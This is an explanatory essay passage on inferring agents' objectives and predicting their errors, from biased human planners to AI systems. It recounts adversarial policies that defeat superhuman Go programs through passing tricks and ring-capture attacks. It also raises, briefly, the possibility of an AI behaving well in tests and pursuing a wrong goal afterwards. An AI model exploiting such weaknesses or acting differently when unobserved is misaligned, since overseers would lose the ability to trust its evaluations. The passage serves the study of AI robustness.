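Researchers have tried to learn the planner from behaviour instead of assuming a particular bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated people moving around a grid with good and bad squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or tempted by nearby rewards, and each type also had a noisy version. A neural network modelled the planner. The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar grids, but they needed a further assumption to avoid the impossibility result. One method assumed that the rewards on some of the grids were known. Another started the network as a near-perfect planner and then let it adjust.

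They judged each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. They also tested how well each method predicted people's moves after the walls on the grid had changed:

| Method | Share of possible reward, average over all types | Moves predicted, perfect planners |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume logit noise | 79.7% | 59.8% |
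| Learn the planner where rewards are known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last method was the best at predicting perfect planners' moves, but the objective it inferred was nearly useless. This illustrates the impossibility result, because a network that can freely fit both the planner and the rewards can predict behaviour well, even on new grids, with the wrong combination of the two.

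The two successful methods lost accuracy by using a neural network to approximate planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning calculation, they recovered 98.1% of the possible reward from people who planned perfectly, compared with about 87% for the learning methods. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. But the exact calculation recovered only 8.7% from people who planned perfectly apart from logit noise, so its advantage depended on having the right model of the person.

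A less flexible approach is to learn how much computation people do. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), Jacob, Gupta and Andreas treat a person as searching step by step for a good action and stopping after a certain time. They estimate that time together with the person's goals. A chess player who looks only two moves ahead will avoid a trap that takes two moves to spring but miss one that takes four. A fixed amount of noise does not capture this pattern.

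Jacob and colleagues applied the model to people's routes, descriptions of things and chess moves. It matched or outperformed models with logit noise in all three tasks, and the estimated amounts of computation rose with measures such as the players' skill. The model still describes an agent pursuing an objective, but limited computation replaces some of the noise. It therefore predicts some specific mistakes without the modeller having to list them.

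*Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2020) tests whether behaviour fits an agent that chooses how much information to acquire, and estimates both the agent's rewards and its cost of acquiring information. However, Rawat and Rust found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of agents with limited rationality, or on telling whether such agents choose badly because they cannot work out the best action or because their beliefs are wrong.

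### People who are still learning what they want

All these methods assume that the person's way of choosing stays the same while the analyst watches. But someone who has just joined a film service may try comedies, documentaries and thrillers before finding out that they like thrillers best. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what the analyst can infer while the person is still learning what they like.

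One kind of imperfect agent is a *no-regret* learner. It may choose badly at first, but its average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can do almost as well as this learner by assuming that its latest choice is the best one. But no method is guaranteed to find out how much better that option is than the others. A viewer who ends up watching only thrillers might like them slightly more than comedies or much more.

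The second kind of learner gradually learns the true values of the options but continues to choose between them with logit noise. An observer who knows the precision can recover the gaps in value from how often the learner chooses each option. Suppose a new commuter uses the two roads equally often for 20 days and then takes the motorway 73% of the time. After 100 days the overall motorway share is about 68%, which implies a gap of 1.5 minutes instead of the true 2. After 1,000 days the estimate is 1.9, because the early choices make up a smaller share of the total. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this kind of averaging works in general if the learner improves fast enough. They leave open whether an observer can also be guaranteed to match this learner's eventual choice probabilities closely.

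A film service that only needs to suggest something the viewer will enjoy can use the simple rule for the no-regret learner. To find out whether the viewer would pay extra for more thrillers, it needs to know how strong the preference is, and it can no longer learn that from a viewer who has stopped watching anything but thrillers.

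## Modelling AI systems, including ones more capable than the modeller

A game-playing program's objective is known because its designers chose it. The best programs are hard to model because they play better than any person, although a modeller can still predict who will win. A modeller who cannot find the best move cannot use Dennett's method of working it out and expecting the program to play it. An error-based model is no easier to build, because the modeller would have to recognise the program's mistakes.

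### Predicting the result without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines trying to predict a game between Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player can only guess the best move they can find themselves, whoever's turn it is, but can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may not know which way the car will turn at the next junction but still expects to arrive. The visitor only needs to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city.

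In the comments, a reader replies that this is an ordinary feature of control systems. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather. The comparison is a good one, but it also suggests a limit, since a thermostat keeps the room at 20°C only in weather the heating can cope with.

Chess players routinely forecast results this way. The Elo rating system gives each player a number and predicts the stronger player's average score, counting a draw as half a win:

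expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

This is the logit rule for two options, with ratings in place of values. Without knowing the moves, we can forecast that a player rated 200 points higher should score 76%, and one rated 400 points higher 91%.

Whether a person can still find mistakes in a chess engine's play depends on their skill and how long they have to think. Arbital's advice to trust an engine's surprising moves is meant for ordinary players. Yudkowsky allows that a grandmaster with hours to think might find a better move, and he does not claim that every odd-looking engine move must be clever. Engines have improved since Arbital's 2015 example, so there are fewer mistakes for people to find.

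### A pattern that defeats superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mainly by playing against itself. They trained a second program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass, but it could also query KataGo's network to forecast its replies.

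The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead. The researchers then blocked such passes and repeated the training, which produced a different attack. The new adversary let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although its training took less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

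Raising KataGo's search from 4,096 positions per move to 10 million reduced the adversary's win rate only from 97% to 72%. A model that attributed KataGo's errors to limited search would therefore have overestimated how much extra search would help.

The adversary also loses to amateur Go players. Under the Elo formula, its 97% win rate against KataGo puts it about 600 points above KataGo, but its losses put it below amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat. No set of ratings can fit both results, just as no utility function could fit the professor's circular preferences.

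People can use the pattern too. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program without computer help. Similar attacks work against several other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

A program can thus be far better than people on average and still make errors that people can predict. Someone who knows the pattern can forecast that KataGo will lose, and roughly how. KataGo stopped being efficient relative to these amateurs when they learned the pattern, even though its play had not changed. Failing to find predictable errors is therefore good evidence that there are none only if someone has searched hard for them.

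Training does only part of that searching. In theory, an idealised version of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real self-play removes only the errors that come up in the program's own games. A comment on *Go has been un-solved* estimates that rings of stones appeared in much less than a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games, too few for it to learn a general way of judging them.

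### Three repairs and the attacks that followed

KataGo's developer began repairing the weakness in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games from positions with such rings. The repaired program defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against it. They also tested a more thorough repair, in which they took an earlier version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. KataGo plays at a superhuman level when it examines 64 positions per move, and the new adversaries beat it at much higher settings:

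| Repaired program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |

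In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The last attack in the table used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program it defeated.

A reader of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* suspected that the type of neural network was at fault. All the vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of the board. The reader suggested that training such a network against one attack might only move the weakness elsewhere. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by building a strong Go program around a transformer, a different type of network, and found that it also lost to ring attacks. They now suspect that the fault lies in self-play.

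People find the different rings similar and about equally easy to defend against. The repaired programs seem to have learned particular rings instead of the general idea. In a comment on *Beyond the board*, KataGo's developer points out that the number of possible ring positions is enormous, and an adversary needs to find only one kind that works.

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not hold for today's KataGo. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, has since beaten KataGo without using a trick of this kind. He won their July 2026 match 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites South Korea's Yonhap agency. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours for the deciding game, which he won by avoiding fights and securing territory.

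Most people in the Go world had expected Shin to lose. They knew both players' objectives but misjudged how much the handicap and time limits would offset the difference in skill. Forecasting the result requires a good estimate of that difference as well as the right objective.

### Repeated runs of a language model

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a researcher can separate their bias from their noise directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models each question at least 30 times and measured

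error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance)

For the two drivers described earlier, the share of error due to variance would be 100% for Ann, whose errors average zero, and about 4% for Bob, who always allows too little time. The researchers wanted to know whether future AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by behaving erratically.

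In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They used multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, programming tasks, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For the programming tasks, they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed. Much stronger models have since replaced the models they tested.

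Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. These questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

The results for larger models were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, the variance share fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned where the target was sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

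Averaging several answers reduces the variance but does not change the bias. Suppose a model's squared bias is 9 and its variance is 16, so variance makes up 64% of the error. Averaging 16 independent answers cuts the variance to 1 and its share of the error to 10%. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell at the expected rate. Averaging is less useful for an agent whose actions cannot be undone.

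The safety questions also roughly test whether a model's choices fit a single objective. A model with a settled preference about being disconnected should answer questions about it much the same way each time. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response to one such question in nearly every run. This is only weak evidence against a settled preference, because the researchers compared the text of open-ended answers, and two answers can express the same view in different words.

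### What the variance share leaves out

Critics objected that "incoherence" was a misleading name for this measure. If a model's squared bias falls from 5 to 1 and its variance from 5 to 3, both kinds of error shrink, but its incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer has zero incoherence. A player who correctly mixes heads and tails at random in matching pennies would look erratic to anyone who scored each choice against a fixed answer.

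They also questioned the link between bias and wrong goals. A small model may give the same wrong answer every time because it cannot solve the problem, and that error doesn't show what the model would pursue if it could. The comparison between long and short attempts also doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. For some questions, a long argument may be able to support more answers than a short one can.

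After these criticisms, Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post about the work. They now say that the measure describes what errors look like, not how often they occur, and they call the relation between error-incoherence and a model's intelligence "inconsistent". They still regard the finding about longer reasoning as their most robust, and they accept that the method needs tasks with a known right answer. Measuring bias is worthwhile because it would reveal a system that pursued the same wrong goal in every run, but it would not reveal one that behaved well during the tests and pursued the goal only afterwards.

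For someone who wants to predict a model's errors, there is a further problem. Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and the model answers B with probability *p* and A otherwise. Score A as 0 and B as 1. The mean squared error is *p*, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so

variance share = p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p

If the model is wrong in one run out of five, variance makes up 80% of its error. Yet an observer can predict the direction of every error, because the model always answers B when it is wrong. As the model becomes more accurate, the variance share rises towards 100%, but every wrong answer is still B. A high variance share therefore shows that an observer cannot predict which runs will go wrong, though the observer may still be able to predict what the wrong answer will be.

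### Errors that many systems share

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, compared different systems instead of repeated runs. They mainly studied fast systems that choose an agent's next action by scoring a list of options, without writing out reasoning. The situations came from household simulations, text games, customer service, web browsing and programming. In each of 19,663 situations, they asked the systems what the agent should do next and, separately, factual questions such as whether the last action had succeeded.

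For the six most accurate systems, which include GPT-6.1, a slower reasoning model tested for comparison, 73–85% of wrong choices came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. And the errors fell in the same places. All 14 of the competent fast systems got the facts right and the action wrong in the same 141 situations. If each system had failed this way in an unrelated fifth of the situations, the expected number of such overlaps would be

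19,663 × 0.2¹⁴ ≈ 0.000003

The 14 systems are not really independent, however. Six are the language model Qwen3.8-27B or adaptations of it, so some shared errors probably come from shared training. But the overlap also includes systems built on other models, and it is far too large to be due to chance.

This does not contradict the findings of Hägele and colleagues, because repeated runs of one model and comparisons between models measure different things. Suppose again that the right answer is A:

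| Behaviour of two models | Variance share within each model | Do they share an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Both always answer B | 0% | Yes |
| One always answers B, the other always C | 0% | No |
| Both answer B in one run out of five, otherwise A | 80% | Yes |

Running a model again helps in the last case but not in the first two. Asking another model helps in the second case, where disagreement between the two models shows that at least one is wrong, but not in the first. The fast systems vary much less between runs than reasoning models do. When Li and colleagues retested one five days later, it made the same choice in 96.3% of 2,783 situations, so most of its errors probably count as bias.

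When similar systems share errors, a modeller can use the failures of existing ones to predict where a new one will fail. Shared errors may also point to a cause. In the household simulation, giving one system extra facts raised its accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, while telling it the next sub-goal raised it by 16. A modeller could therefore keep the objective and add one specific error, that the system often fails to work out the next step towards it.

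Reasoning before acting reduced the number of errors but did not change their kind. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 88% of situations, compared with 81% for the best fast system. But in 85% of the situations where it chose wrongly, it had answered every factual question correctly, a larger share than for any fast system.

### What behaviour reveals about new settings

A modeller may be unable to predict what an AI will do in a new setting, even if the AI makes no errors and the modeller knows its objective and has unlimited records of its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for an AI that chooses using an internal model of how the world works. The paper assumes that this internal model correctly predicts the effects of the AI's actions in the setting where people have observed it, but internal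 models that agree in that setting can make different predictions elsewhere.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to give as many patients as possible a good outcome. Blood pressure also affects the outcome:

| Share of all patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure, good outcome | 20% | 40% |
| Good blood pressure, bad outcome | 20% | 0% |
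| Other patients, good outcome | 20% | 20% |
| Other patients, bad outcome | 40% | 40% |

B succeeds for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the AI chooses B. Now suppose all its patients take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Nothing changes for the 40% who would have had good blood pressure anyway. The records do not show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure was good. A's success rate could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and B's from 40% to 100%.

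The AI's internal model predicts some particular rate for each treatment, but its past choices do not reveal which. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the observations:

| | Without the second drug | With it, first model | With it, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A succeeds | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B succeeds | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would keep choosing B, while one with the second would switch to A. More records from the original setting would not help distinguish the two models, because both predict the same records.

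Sometimes behaviour does guarantee a prediction. Suppose 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and patients who both had good blood pressure and did well made up 72% of all patients under B and 36% under A. With the second drug, B would then succeed for at least 72% of patients and A for at most 46%, since only 10% of responses are unknown. B would have the higher success rate under any internal model that fits the records, so the modeller can be sure that the AI will not choose A.

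Bellot and colleagues call an AI *weakly predictable* in a new setting if an observer can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if only one action remains. Their theorem covers changes that fix some feature of the setting, as the second drug fixes blood pressure. An observer can rule out an action exactly when its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the action ruled out is the dangerous one. Ruling out an action becomes harder as the new conditions become rarer in the records.

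Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer also cannot infer from behaviour alone what an AI predicts about the harm or unfairness of its own decisions. Real systems make mistakes too, so they could still take an action that the theorem rules out.

KataGo's ordinary games had the same gap as the medical records, with too few large rings of stones to show much about how it would handle one. Researchers found out by creating such positions. A hospital could likewise test the AI on simulated patients who take the second drug before letting it treat real patients. The test would show which treatment the AI chooses for them, but not whether that treatment works.
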